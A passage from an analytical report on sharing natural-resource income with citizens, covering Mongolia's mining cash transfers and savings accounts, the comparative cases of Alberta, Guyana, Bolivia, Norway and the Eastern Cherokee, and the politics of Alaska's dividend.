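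Most of the 2011 spending was cash for citizens. Each person received 21,000 tugriks a month, or 252,000 over the year, which comes to about 709 billion tugriks for 2.81 million people. If the government had paid out only the 300 billion tugriks of mining revenue, each person would have received about 107,000 tugriks for the year, or 8,900 a month, and nothing would have been left for the fund's other spending, such as student tuition fees.

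The government filled the gap of about 500 billion tugriks with loans and prepayments from mining companies. Ivanhoe Mines, the lead investor in the Oyu Tolgoi copper mine, had already advanced $100 million. A prepayment works much like a loan because it reduces what the state will collect later. The government was counting on revenue from two large mines to repay these advances, but development of both stalled. One reason was that the government tried to renegotiate the Oyu Tolgoi contract for a larger ownership share, which delayed that mine for two years.

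In 2012 the fund took $310 million from Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that manages a huge coal deposit. At the previous year's exchange rate, the universal payment cost about $47 million a month, so the money was enough for roughly six and a half months. The transfer left the company technically insolvent. To keep operating, it borrowed from the state's development bank and agreed to sell coal to its Chinese trading partner, Chalco, at a heavy discount. The state therefore gave up some future coal income to fund cash payments in an election year.

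Citizens still received only about a third of the promised 1.5 million tugriks in cash. In 2010 the government had agreed with protesters to pay 500,000 in cash by 2012 and provide the other million in kind, for example by covering tuition fees and housing deposits. The payments in the table add up to 498,000 tugriks per person, almost exactly the reduced cash promise, but the government had to borrow heavily to make them.

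### Lower poverty and a lasting debt

The payments helped poor people a great deal while they lasted. In 2011, the cash equalled 70 per cent of what the poorest tenth of Mongolians would otherwise have spent, compared with 5 per cent for the richest tenth.

Yeung and Howes estimated the effect on poverty by subtracting the transfer from average spending per person in each tenth of the population. In 2011, 33.7 per cent of Mongolians were poor, and 47.1 per cent would have been poor without the transfer. With a higher poverty line, the figures were 46.0 and 57.9 per cent.

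The poverty estimate assumes that people spent all of the transfer and would have earned the same without it, and it ignores any effect on prices. If the payments raised inflation, as many Mongolians believed, prices would have been lower without them, so the payments reduced poverty by less than estimated. The data were also averages for ten groups, not a survey of individual households. Even so, a flat payment this large relative to poor people's spending must have reduced poverty considerably in 2011.

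The estimate for 2012 is less reliable. Yeung and Howes report a reduction of 11 percentage points, based on an actual poverty rate of 21.6 per cent. But their annex puts that year's rate at 27.4 per cent, which would make the reduction 5.2 points.

None of these figures include the cost of repaying the money. When parliament replaced the Human Development Fund in 2016, the fund still owed 1.071 trillion tugriks. Citizens had received about 1.4 trillion tugriks in cash between 2010 and 2012. The debt passed to a new savings fund, the Future Heritage Fund, which could not start saving for later generations until it had cleared the debt in 2019.

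Mongolia's public external debt also rose, from 30.8 per cent of GDP in 2010 to 48.3 per cent in 2012. The payments caused only part of that increase, because the government was also borrowing for many other purposes in 2012, when it sold $1.5 billion of bonds abroad.

### Protests over late payments

In early April 2010 people protested because the payments were behind schedule. The government offered extra social services instead of cash, but the protesters refused. The government eventually agreed to a payment timetable, constitutional amendments and requirements to report on how it used the money. When later payments were late, people protested again.

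Yeung and Howes think this suggests citizens are more likely to hold a government to account when they expect a dividend. The reporting requirements give that idea some support. But the protesters mainly wanted money that politicians had promised them, and the government met their demand by borrowing. People who expected mining revenue to fund the payments should also have objected when the fund spent more than twice what it earned. The transfer did not vary with mining revenue, so recipients had no reason to notice a shortfall until the money ran out.

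Mongolia's company shares provide somewhat better evidence. In 2011 the government set aside 20 per cent of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi for citizens and gave each 1,072 shares. A movement named after that number later demanded open shareholder meetings, dividends and detailed information about the company's performance. The company responded by opening an information centre and a hotline.

In 2020 the company promised a dividend of 90 tugriks a share, or 96,480 tugriks (about $34) for anyone who still had all 1,072 shares. Unlike recipients of a fixed payment, these shareholders had a reason to care about the company's profits. But their power was limited, because the state kept almost 85 per cent of the company and set its dividends, and citizens could sell their shares only to the government.

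### A ban on promises but not on payments

In December 2011 parliament amended the election law to stop parties from promising cash from mining revenue, and the leaders of both main parties signed agreements to comply. The universal payments ended in June 2012, the month of the next election, by which time many Mongolians thought them wasteful.

The ban stopped parties from competing with ever larger promises, but the government could still hand out money before a vote. Just before the 2012 election, elderly citizens received 1 million tugriks each in exchange for their coal-company shares. Shortly before the 2016 election, the government offered to buy back a third of each citizen's shares for 300,426 tugriks. In May 2020, a month before another election, it announced a fivefold increase in the child payment, justifying it as coronavirus relief.

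Parliament's 2019 election law bans campaign promises to give citizens "gifts, shares, or their equivalents" from mining revenue. The Natural Resource Governance Institute points out that the wording covers shares of revenue but not dividends or shares in a company. A party could therefore promise to make every citizen a shareholder and then pay dividends.

### The child payment after 2012

The child payment lasted much longer than the payment to all citizens. Both main parties supported its return in October 2012, at 20,000 tugriks (then about $14.70) a month for everyone under 18. This was 1,000 tugriks less than each child had received under the universal scheme, so nearly all of the cut fell on adults.

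By 2014 the programme reached about 994,000 children, more than 99 per cent of those eligible, and cost 1.5 per cent of GDP. International lenders kept asking the government to restrict it to poor families. Parliament refused in 2015, and Development Pathways says many Mongolians considered income tests unfair because they left some children out. In 2017 Mongolia needed another IMF bailout and agreed to limit the payment to the poorest children. It resumed paying for all children in 2019.

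The financing changed more than the coverage did. The state budget paid the original 3,000 tugriks, the first development fund paid the 2007 supplement, and the Human Development Fund paid the whole amount from 2012. When parliament replaced that fund in 2016, it reserved none of the new fund's money for cash transfers. The child payment then had to compete for money in the general budget, as Alaska's dividend did after the 2017 court ruling.

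The government left the payment at 20,000 tugriks for most of the decade. By early 2020 that was worth about $7, half its dollar value in 2012. Families who bought mostly local goods lost less, but the payment was not indexed to domestic inflation. The increase to 100,000 tugriks in 2020 more than restored its value. No rule required the increase, which the government decided on a month before an election.

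### Savings accounts without withdrawals

On 19 April 2024 parliament took a different approach to sharing mining income when it passed the *Law of Mongolia on National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2024), which combined three funds. The Future Heritage Fund saves for later generations, a development fund pays for public projects, and a Savings Fund keeps an account for every living citizen.

The Savings Fund receives the dividends on the state's shares in mining companies, up to a 34 per cent stake in each company. If a company pays out 100 billion tugriks in dividends, the fund receives 34 billion whether the state owns 34 per cent of the company or all of it.

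Citizens cannot withdraw this money as cash. The law defines each account as a record of the sums allocated to a person, plus interest and minus spending. The money itself stays in a state account at the central bank, and the law allows citizens to use it only for health, education and housing.

The government approved the detailed rules on 20 December 2024 and credited each citizen with 135,000 tugriks, according to the Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account*. The ministry later put the 2024 total at 495.6 billion tugriks for 3,565,966 people, or about 139,000 each. It reported another 131 billion for the first half of 2025, or about 37,000 each, in *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens’ Individual Savings Accounts*.

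People cannot use the accounts until 2030. The news site Shuud.mn (2026) reported in February a projection that each citizen would have 10 million tugriks by then. This looks far too high, because at the 2024 rate an account would take about 70 years to reach that amount without interest.

The accounts avoid the main mistake of 2010 because the government credits them with dividends that companies have already paid. But a citizen who cannot spend the balance has little to lose if the rules change before 2030. The Open Society Forum's *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation* warned that parliament had passed the law hastily, after several earlier public funds had failed.

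### The fight over the 2027 dividend

The accounts faced their first serious test in September 2026. Prime Minister Nyam-Osoryn Uchral told parliament that Mongolia had persuaded its partners in Oyu Tolgoi to start paying dividends in 2027, ten years early, according to the public broadcaster MNB (2026). The government included 3 trillion tugriks (about $870 million) from these dividends in its draft budget.

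The state owns 34 per cent of Oyu Tolgoi, so under the 2024 law all the dividends it receives from the mine should go into citizens' accounts. The government instead proposed a one-off law to spend 2 trillion tugriks on energy and education, with further sums for ports, farming, health and other sectors. MNB reported that only the remainder would go to the Savings Fund. This would have been fiscal capture, since the money legally belonged in individual accounts. Democratic Party MPs objected that the state was funding projects with money it could give to citizens.

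The government opened an online consultation on 14 October but withdrew its bill nine days later, before the consultation closed. Meanwhile, a petition with 100,094 signatures asked for 857,000 tugriks (about $250) in cash for every citizen, which is 3 trillion tugriks divided by 3.5 million people. In early November President Ukhnaagiin Khürelsükh cited this support and told ministers to transfer the dividend to citizens' bank accounts as it came in. The finance minister accepted that this would raise inflation but said the government would change the law to pay out 2 trillion tugriks in cash, according to the news site Unen.mn (2026).

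On 3 December two parliamentary committees backed a cash payment and asked the government to submit a bill before the session ended on 31 December. They did not name an amount. Shuud.mn expected the ruling party to use the payment in its campaign for the presidential election on 25 February 2027.

At that point Mongolia had not received the money. MNB reported that Oyu Tolgoi and its main owner, the mining company Rio Tinto, were working on a plan in response to the government's target of 3 trillion tugriks, according to a letter from them that the finance minister presented on 11 November. The final dividend depends on the mine's accounts for 2026. If politicians promise 857,000 tugriks and the mine pays less, the government will have to choose, as in 2011, between borrowing and disappointing voters. The president's proposal to pay money out only as it arrives would avoid this if parliament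 writes it into the law.

A central bank official estimated that handing out the dividend would add 1 to 1.8 percentage points to inflation by late 2027, while other economists expected 3 to 4 points. Even if prices rose by an extra 4 per cent, 857,000 tugriks would lose only about 33,000 tugriks in purchasing power. Citizens would lose more in savings, since the dividend would otherwise have gone into their accounts.

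The petition is some evidence that people will defend their share of resource income. It helped dissuade the government from spending the dividend on its own projects, though the approaching election probably helped too. But the petitioners wanted cash and did not defend the savings accounts. The ban on cash withdrawals was part of an ordinary law, so parliament could set it aside with another as soon as the first large dividend was expected.

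## Other ways of sharing resource income, from one-off bonuses to earmarked pensions

In Alaska, Iran and Mongolia, governments promised regular payments and later cut them, let inflation erode them or borrowed to make them. Alberta and Guyana avoided such a promise by paying one-off bonuses. Bolivia uses a tax on oil and gas to help fund an old-age pension. Norway spends its oil money on public services and pays no individual dividend. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe in North Carolina, gives each member an equal share of its casino profits.

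### Alberta's two oil payments

The Canadian province of Alberta tried an oil dividend 25 years before Alaska. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *A Bill to Enable Citizens of Alberta to Participate Directly* (1957) set aside one third of the province's oil and gas royalties for a Citizens Dividend Fund. Adults with ten years' residence could claim a payment.

The scheme lasted two years. In August 1958, Premier Ernest Manning suspended the dividend and announced a five-year programme for schools, hospitals and municipalities, according to an article reposted by the blogger plawiuk (2022). The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *A Bill to amend The Oil and Gas Royalties Dividend Act* (1959) stopped payments for "1959 and subsequent years" and moved the fund's remaining money to general revenue. This was fiscal capture, because the law had reserved the royalties for individuals.

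In September 2005, Alberta Premier Ralph Klein announced a bonus, which the government set at C$400 for every resident. The province was heading for record resource revenue of C$14.3 billion and a surplus of C$8.7 billion for the fiscal year, according to Investment Executive. Klein told residents not to expect such payouts to continue because they were "predicated on windfalls only," Petroleum News reported.

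The law matched his warning. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Alberta Resource Rebate Statutes Amendment Act, 2005* (2005) gave each eligible adult C$400, plus C$400 for each child, by treating the money as a refund of overpaid provincial income tax for 2005. A reserve called the Alberta Sustainability Fund could cover the cost. The Act allowed no appeals and barred eligibility decisions from 30 June 2007, which ended further claims.

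Alberta's $400 rebate cheques went out in January 2006. Adults had to have filed a 2004 tax return, and people in prison on 1 September 2005 got nothing, but nearly everyone else qualified. Alberta Finance's *$400 rebate cheques will arrive in the new year* (2005) put the administrative cost at about C$10 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

The rebate cost about C$1.3 billion, or 9 per cent of that year's resource revenue. Sharing one third of the revenue, the proportion set in the 1957 law, would have given each of Alberta's 3.25 million people about C$1,470. The law itself would have paid less, because it covered only royalties. The province put more of the windfall into savings and construction than into cheques. The Government of Alberta reported adding more than C$2 billion to the Heritage Fund, its main savings fund.

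Some critics thought the rebate was a poor way to return money. Scott Hennig of the Canadian Taxpayers Federation pointed out that the province charged residents a C$528 health premium and then gave C$400 back. He would have abolished the premium, he recalled in *'Ralph Bucks' 14 years later* (CTV News, 2020).

By then, matching the original C$400 would have taken just under C$500. Alberta never repeated the payment. Oil prices crashed in 2008, and the province ran a deficit in all but one of the following years up to 2020. Alberta had no dividend to cut, so it avoided Alaska's yearly fight over the dividend, but its residents also had no payment to give them a reason to watch over the province's savings.

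### Guyana's grants during an oil boom

Guyana, a small South American country that began producing oil in 2019, has paid its bonus twice. In 2024 more than 600,000 people received G$100,000 each, and the 2026 budget set aside G$60 billion for a second round, according to INews Guyana's *BUDGET 2026* (2026). Every citizen aged 18 or over can claim it. The second grant is also G$100,000, so any rise in prices since 2024 reduces what it can buy.

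No formula or dedicated law fixes future payments of the grant. President Irfaan Ali's government decides on it and funds it through the yearly budget. OilNOW's *President Ali says every Guyanese over 18 to get $100k payout* notes that people had expected another grant since the campaign for the September 2025 election. Ali has also pledged "other cash grants" over the next five years, without a timetable, according to *$100k cash grant for Guyanese 18 years and older in Budget 2026* from Guyana's Department of Public Information.

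This resembles Mongolia's election promises, but on a much smaller scale. Our Today's *Guyana announces record G$1.55 trillion (US$7.5 billion) budget* puts the cost of the 2026 grant at US$287 million. PwC's *Guyana National Budget Insights 2026* (2026) reports that the government could withdraw about US$2.37 billion from its oil fund for that year's budget. The grant equals 12 per cent of that amount. Sharing out all of it would have given 600,000 adults nearly US$4,000 each, instead of US$480.

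Other government spending is the bigger risk to future grants. Oil money pays for nearly a third of the budget. Colibri Advisory's *2026 National Budget Guyana* (2026) reports expected oil income of about US$2.8 billion in 2026, of which the government planned to spend 86 per cent, and says yearly withdrawals should reach US$4.33 billion by 2029. If oil prices fall, ministers will still have to fund the salaries and construction they have already committed to, but they can skip a cash grant without changing any law.

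The 2026 grant went first to 48,858 government employees, because the state already had their bank details. Other citizens had to register, so the share of them who receive it will depend on how well registration works.

### Bolivia's pension as gas revenue falls

Since 2008, Bolivia has paid a monthly pension, the Renta Dignidad, to people aged 60 and over. A tax on oil and gas production, the IDH, funds part of it.

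That source has shrunk quickly. Bolivia's gas output fell from 51.5 million cubic metres a day in 2018 to 27.3 million in 2025, and the state's total income from oil and gas fell from $2.28 billion to $1.01 billion, according to the state oil company, YPFB (2026). The IDH alone raised $1,045 million in 2022 and $469 million in 2025, so a programme with a fixed share of the tax would have lost 55 per cent of that income in three years. YPFB projected that the tax would raise $373 million in 2026.

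Bolivia's government raised the pension anyway. It declared a national economic emergency in December 2025 (Government of Bolivia, *Decreto Supremo 5503*, 2025), and Rosales (2026) reported plans for a higher pension in the new year. The law firm Ferrere's summary, *Social measures for the protection of family income*, puts the increase at 150 bolivianos, or 4.5 per cent of the new monthly minimum wage. The government also raised the Juancito Pinto, a cash bonus for schoolchildren, from 200 to 300 bolivianos.

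For every million pensioners, an extra 150 bolivianos a month costs 1.8 billion bolivianos a year. At the official exchange rate of about 7 to the dollar that Bolivia kept for more than a decade, that is $257 million, or more than half of what the IDH raised in 2025. The tax can't cover the increase without taking money from its other uses, so the government will need other taxes, spending cuts or loans. If it relies on the central bank, as Iran did, inflation could offset some of the increase.

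Public investment in the gas regions did much worse than the pension. In Tarija, a gas-producing department in the south, the research centre Populi found that IDH transfers fell from 646 bolivianos per resident in 2014 to 90 in 2025, and gas royalties from 7,705 to 457. Public investment fell by 98 per cent, from 4,563 bolivianos per resident to 71.

When the gas money ran short, older people kept receiving their pensions, while Tarija lost nearly all its investment. The pension may have been politically harder to cut because almost every family has or expects to have a pensioner. But it could also draw on the national treasury, whereas Tarija had almost no revenue of its own.

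Bolivia spent gas money on much besides pensions, so the pension's effect is hard to isolate. The French development agency (AFD, 2026) notes that Bolivia went from the most unequal country in its region in 2005 to the least unequal. Education spending has been 8 per cent of GDP since 2014, twice the average for Latin America and the Caribbean. But life expectancy is 69, the same as 25 years earlier.

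### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway saves its oil income in the Government Pension Fund Global, which in 2024 was worth about 490 per cent of the country's yearly output outside oil and gas, according to the IMF (2025). The government withdraws money each year to cover the gap between its spending and its non-oil revenue. Residents receive public services but no individual payment.

Norway's fiscal rule, a political guideline rather than a statute, ties withdrawals to the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation). If a fund of 100 earns 3 above inflation and the government spends 3, the fund keeps its purchasing power. Norway assumed a real return of 4 per cent in 2001 and lowered this to 3 per cent from its 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. By lowering the estimate, the government tightened its own limit on withdrawals.

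Norway has also stayed within the limit recently. *The National Budget 2026* (Norwegian government, 2025) planned to spend 579 billion kroner, or 2.8 per cent of the fund, and *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian government, 2026) lowered the share to 2.7 per cent. Divided equally among about 5.6 million residents, the planned sum would have paid each roughly 103,000 kroner. The money instead went into a budget that included 85 billion kroner of support for Ukraine.

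Hammond believed that politicians drain a fund when no dividend recipients are watching it. Norway's fund is strong evidence against this as a general rule, because it has grown very large without paying anyone a dividend. Alaska has many dividend recipients, yet it draws a larger share of its fund each year than Norway does.

Still, public services create pressure to spend more. Norway withdrew 368 billion kroner in 2023 and 417 billion in 2024, and planned to withdraw 579 billion in 2026, according to IPE, which covers pension investment. Spending stayed below 3 per cent of the fund because the fund grew too. BNN Bloomberg's *Norway slows oil wealth spending in draft 2025 budget* (2024) noted that a weaker krone had raised the fund's value in kroner, and so the amount politicians could spend under the rule.

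The IMF thought the rule had served Norway well but worried that spending was rising and tended to grow in good times. Hansjörg Blöchliger of the OECD describes a debate about adding a separate limit on spending.

Comparing Norway with Alaska doesn't show whether spending on services protects a fund better than paying cheques does. Norway's government can raise money from income and sales taxes without drawing on its fund, whereas Alaska has no state income or sales tax. That difference could explain Norway's restraint even if the absence of a dividend had no effect.

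### The Eastern Cherokee and their casinos

The Eastern Band's payments come from casino profits, not resource rent. The tribe has about 16,000 members and owns two casinos in North Carolina. Half of the profits go to members and half to the tribal government.

*Eastern Cherokee per capita payouts up 12 percent* (2006) records a first payment of $575 in 1995 and a payment of $4,699 to each of 13,500 members in December 2006. The table shows pre-tax yearly totals for later years. The 2022 and 2023 totals are calculated from the percentage changes in Smoky Mountain News' *Per cap numbers indicate faltering casino revenues* (2023).

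| Year | Total paid per member |
|---|---|
| 2012 | just over $7,000 |
| 2019 | $13,523 |
| 2020 | $10,758 |
| 2022 | about $16,700 |
| 2023 | about $15,300 |

After adjusting for US inflation, the 2023 total was about 65 per cent higher than in 2012 but about 5 per cent lower than in 2019. The pandemic closed or emptied casinos in 2020, and the December payment fell by about a third, from a record $7,214 to $4,899 (Kays 2020, *Pandemic hit to per cap payments smaller than feared*). Two competitors then opened within reach of the tribe's customers, one near Charlotte in 2021 and another in Bristol, Virginia, in 2022.

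Members therefore lose income in bad years because the business earns less, not because the council takes their share. A 2016 version of the tribal code (Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, 2016) puts 50 per cent of gaming revenue into the fund for individual payments "at all times". In 2004, according to the IMF, the economists Nancy Birdsall and Arvind Subramanian proposed the same share as a minimum for Iraq's oil revenue.

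The tribe also can't change the split as easily as Alaska's legislature can cut a dividend. US law requires a tribe to have a revenue allocation plan before it makes such payments from casinos on its land. Amending the plan is slow and needs federal approval, as the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *GenWell Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains. The tribal government already gets half of the profits, so it has less need to take the members' half.

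The tribe has made different choices where it has more freedom. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *An ordinance to amend CC Chapter 55D* (2026) divides the tribe's income from casinos and a racetrack business in other states. It assigns half to the tribe's "general welfare", 34 per cent to debt and 16 per cent to running programmes, and reserves none specifically for equal individual payments. However, the council approved a new yearly payment from the tribe's cannabis business, starting in April 2026 (McKie B.P., 2026, *Growing and growing*).

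The tribe now also lets adults take their casino money as a general welfare benefit, which is free of federal income tax, if they give up the taxable payment. Moss and his colleagues wanted governments to tax resource payments so that recipients would ask how the government spent the money. This tax went to the federal government, so removing it probably had little effect on members' interest in how their own council spends.

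Every enrolled member of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians is entitled to a share, though the tribe holds children's money in trust. Since April 2026, members have been able to withdraw some of it each year from age 18, but 18- and 19-year-olds must first finish school or an equivalent and take an online finance course, according to the tribe's *EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026).

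The payments continue, and the tribe's chief auditor, Blankenship (2026), found no significant problems with the one issued on 1 June 2026. But outsiders may no longer be able to track the amounts, because the principal chief said in November 2023 that the tribe planned to show them only to members.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Still paying? | Value of the payment | Coverage | Did the government follow its rule? |
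|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 1957 law | No, ended after two years | Lower in the second year | Adults with ten years' residence | No, it took the money for general revenue |
| Alberta, 2006 | No, paid once as planned | C$400, never repeated | Nearly all residents | Yes |
| Guyana | Yes, second grant in 2026 | G$100,000 both times | Citizens aged 18 and over who register | No lasting rule to follow |
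| Bolivia, Renta Dignidad | Yes | Raised for 2026 | People aged 60 and over | Payments continued, but the earmarked tax shrank |
| Norway | No individual payment | None | None, but everyone can use the services | Yes, in recent budgets |
| Eastern Cherokee | Yes | Rose about 65% in real terms from 2012 to 2023 | All enrolled members | Apparently, with half of casino profits paid out |

Alaska's experience generalizes fairly well. Alberta's 1957 dividend was backed by a legal share of royalties, but the legislature that created the share could also abolish it. The Eastern Cherokee share has lasted much longer, plausibly because of the need for outside approval. A national government would struggle to copy that protection because no higher government has to approve its budget.

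Inflation can erode any payment fixed in money, as it did in Iran, but governments sometimes raise such payments, as Bolivia did. Mongolia's mistake of borrowing against a future mine looks easier to avoid. Guyana and Alberta avoided it by paying modest bonuses out of revenue they already had or were collecting, but their residents could not plan around a payment that might never come again.

### Few schemes and a bias towards survivors

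There are too few cases for statistical analysis. Martin Sandbu, writing about countries recovering from war, says that only Alaska has fully implemented direct distribution. He leaves out Alberta's early dividend, perhaps because it excluded so many residents or because few people remember a scheme that ended in the 1950s.

Looking only at schemes that still exist would make these payments seem more durable than they are. It would include Alaska, Bolivia and the Eastern Cherokee but leave out Alberta's dividend and Mongolia's payment to all citizens. Research can have the same bias, since Alaska's dividend has been studied for decades partly because it lasted long enough to study.

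Most comparative work covers when governments adopt such payments, not how long they keep them. Gillies examines the political conditions that make direct distribution possible. *The Political Economy of Direct Dividend Transfers in Resource-Rich Countries* models a leader who divides resource revenue among cash for citizens, public goods, staying in power and personal consumption. Neither records actual payments over time. The World Bank's figures on resource rents cover many countries, but they measure the income rather than what citizens received. No dataset seems to follow every scheme, including the failed ones, from its first payment to its last.

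The places also differ in many ways. Norway has taxes, a huge fund and no dividend, while the Eastern Band has a few thousand families, a business of its own and federal supervision. Any of these features could explain why their arrangements lasted. Guyana's grants are too recent to have faced a long fall in oil prices.

Comparisons within one place are not controlled experiments, but they are more informative than a comparison between Norway and Alaska because they hold more of these things constant. Alaska's legislature left the dividend formula alone while oil revenue was plentiful and overrode it when revenue fell. The Eastern Band reserves half of the profits from its own casinos for members but makes no such promise about its casinos in other states.

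## When the public defends a payment and when it does not

Hammond expected dividend recipients to form a "militant ring" around Alaska's fund. Political scientists call this effect policy feedback. A benefit gives people a reason to act politically, and their action makes the benefit hard for later governments to remove. Alaskan voters protected the fund's earnings in 1999 but did not stop legislators from cutting the dividend after 2016. In Mongolia, support for cash payments fell by half between 2008 and 2014.

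### How a benefit creates its defenders

Paul Pierson compared Ronald Reagan's United States with Margaret Thatcher's Britain in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994). Both leaders wanted a much smaller welfare state but cut less than they had hoped. Pierson argued that this was because people who lose a benefit know exactly what they have lost, while the taxpayers who gain each save very little. Politicians who cut anyway look for ways to make the loss hard to notice. In 1980 Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with wages and tied it to prices alone. No pensioner's payment fell, but the pension dropped steadily further behind wages.

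Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how older Americans became one of the most politically active groups in the country as Social Security, the US public pension, grew. The pension gave them income, free time and a stake in what the government did. It also gave parties and lobby groups such as AARP a reason to recruit them. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to contact officials about Social Security, because they depended on it more. When Reagan proposed cutting early retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0 within days.

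Campbell's account only partly fits an oil dividend. Social Security provides most of the income of many retired people, whereas Alaska's dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Pensioners also share an identity that lobbyists can appeal to. Dividend recipients include teachers, oil workers, parents and business owners, who want different things from the state. Paying everyone creates as many defenders as possible, but they may have little else in common.

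### Votes and surveys in Alaska

In September 1999 the state asked voters whether it should use part of the fund's investment earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation. About 83 per cent said no. The vote was only advisory, but legislators did not start paying for public services from the earnings until 2018.

The size of the majority is striking because the ballot question included a promise that dividends would come first. Many voters presumably did not believe the promise, or thought that a government with access to the earnings would soon want more of them. Hammond had hoped for this reaction. However, voters did not have to give anything up. The state could still cover its deficits from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, and the ballot did not offer a choice between a smaller dividend and a new tax.

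In a 2017 telephone survey, the Economic Security Project, a US group that supports cash payments, asked about 1,000 Alaskan voters whether they would rather have a state income tax or end the dividend. A clear majority chose the tax. In a 1984 survey, two years after the first payment, most people had preferred to end the dividend. The change is good evidence of policy feedback, since people came to value the dividend more after receiving it for decades.

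But the survey question was about ending the dividend, while legislators were only reducing it. Someone who would accept an income tax to save the whole dividend might not accept one to raise it from $1,000 to $2,000. The survey therefore shows strong support for having a dividend, but it is much weaker evidence of how large people want it to be.

### Three elections for governor

Candidates for governor have taken very different positions on the dividend since the 2016 veto.

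| Year | Winner | Share of the vote | Position on the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mike Dunleavy, Republican | 51.4% | Pay the full formula and repay the earlier cuts |
| 2022 | Mike Dunleavy, Republican | 50.3% | A large dividend with a constitutional guarantee |
| 2026 | Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, Democrat | 50.8% | A "reasonable, sustainable" dividend |

Walker, who had halved the dividend, dropped his re-election campaign less than three weeks before the 2018 vote. He ran again in 2022 and came third with about 21 per cent. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, attributes both of Dunleavy's victories to a campaign that put the dividend above everything else, including schools. Persily opposes large dividends, so he had no reason to exaggerate their appeal. Dunleavy also benefited in 2022 from the state paying residents $3,284 each a few weeks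 before the election.

Still, Alaska usually votes Republican, and Dunleavy campaigned heavily on crime in 2018. When he won re-election in 2022, about 70 per cent of voters in the same election rejected a constitutional convention, which some dividend supporters wanted in order to guarantee the payment. This was not a vote against the dividend, since a convention could also have rewritten any other part of the constitution, but most voters were unwilling to take that risk to protect the payment.

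In November 2026 Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, beat three Republicans to win the Alaska governor's race without a ranked-choice runoff. The runner-up, Bernadette Wilson, received 28.1 per cent (Bickerton, 2026). In her election statement, Wilson (2026) promised to restore the dividend set by the legal formula. In his, Kreiss-Tomkins promised help for schools, fisheries and household costs, and did not mention the dividend. He told Heckart (2026) that as a legislator he had supported dividends of $1,000 to $2,000, but not those that "promise the sun, the moon and the stars".

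Kreiss-Tomkins also refused to rule out new taxes. *Does “Pro-Math” mean “Pro-Wealthy”?* (Keithley, 2026) quotes him in 2020 calling a broad-based source of revenue, such as an income or sales tax, "basically inevitable". In August 2026 Kreiss-Tomkins again included broad-based revenue among the subjects he would discuss with the legislature.

His victory shows that a candidate can win without promising the full formula, but not that Alaskans had turned against large dividends. Scripps News' *Democratic gains expand as Alaska elects first Democratic governor in decades* (2026) places it in a national Democratic wave, which Bickerton attributes to the cost of living and the war in Iran. The 2002 assessment that threatening the dividend was "political suicide" no longer holds for a politician who wants to keep it small, though it may still hold for one who wants to end it. Walker, who had proposed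 buying residents out for $10,000 each, was not among the four candidates in November.

### Why legislators could cut a popular payment

Supporters of the dividend disagree about how large it should be. Dave Bronson, one of the losing Republicans, told the Alaska Watchman (2026) that the dividend became controversial when the legislature stopped following the formula instead of updating it. Representative Kevin McCabe, writing in the Alaska Watchman, supports the full formula and opposes "arbitrary splits" of the money drawn from the fund. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) would accept half the draw if the constitution guaranteed it. In *The Big Lie*, Keithley (2026) quotes another Republican legislator, Jubilee Underwood, who wants a "meaningful and sustainable" dividend that the state can afford from existing revenue.

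For fiscal year 2027, half of the draw would be $2.0 billion, or about $3,200 a person, while the formula gives about $3,800. McCabe and Keithley are only about $600 apart, and both want at least $2,000 more than the legislature approved. But a legislator who supports a $1,000 dividend can claim to be protecting the payment too, so broad support for "the dividend" does not produce a majority for any particular amount.

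McCabe describes how this worked when the House settled on $1,500 in April 2026. He had proposed an amendment to lock in the full formula, but the majority coalition rewrote it to cut the dividend. McCabe tried to withdraw the amendment, but the House refused, and the reduction passed by 23 votes to 17. One of the three Republicans who joined the majority had proposed the larger dividend in committee, but changed sides when there was not enough support for taking the money from savings. McCabe, who was on the losing side, regards the cut as a deliberate diversion of residents' money, but his account also shows that some members wanted the large dividend only if savings paid for it.

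The cuts also spread the loss across the whole population, in a form that is easy to miss. The state does not take money out of anyone's account, so a resident just sees a payment of $1,000 arrive and would need to know the formula to see what is missing. The dividend had also always gone up and down with the markets, so people had no fixed amount to compare it with. Political scientists often expect people to ignore a widely spread loss because each person loses so little, but that does not explain Alaska, where a family of four received about $11,000 less in 2026 than under the formula, before counting energy relief.

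A dividend cut takes the smallest share of income from richer households, so they have the least reason to complain. They are also more likely to vote, donate to campaigns and know a legislator.

Cutting the dividend met less organised opposition than the alternatives did. Persily says that full dividends would cost about double what the state spends on public schools. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to fund a larger dividend by vetoing more than $400 million of other spending, including $130 million for the state university. Within weeks his opponents had collected about 49,000 signatures for the first stage of a petition to remove him from office. He later restored much of the money, and that year's dividend was $1,606, far below what the formula would have paid.

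Higher taxes had opponents too. In 2017 the state Senate rejected an income tax by 15 votes to 4. In 2020 about 58 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to raise taxes on the largest oilfields, after a campaign against it that cost around $20 million, most of it paid by oil companies. Dividend recipients had no organisation with comparable money, and none that could bring the same people back to the capital every year, as a teachers' union can.

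A constitutional guarantee would reduce the need for such an organisation, but its supporters could not agree on one either. In 2021 Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead a bipartisan group of legislators from both chambers that recommended protecting the dividend in the constitution as part of a wider budget deal. The following year, a House committee took up a version of his amendment that would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set by ordinary law, but the amendment was not adopted. By December 2026 he was planning another amendment on the Permanent Fund, and had said he would consider including the dividend if the deal also rewrote the formula and raised new revenue.

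### Mongolians who preferred schools and investment

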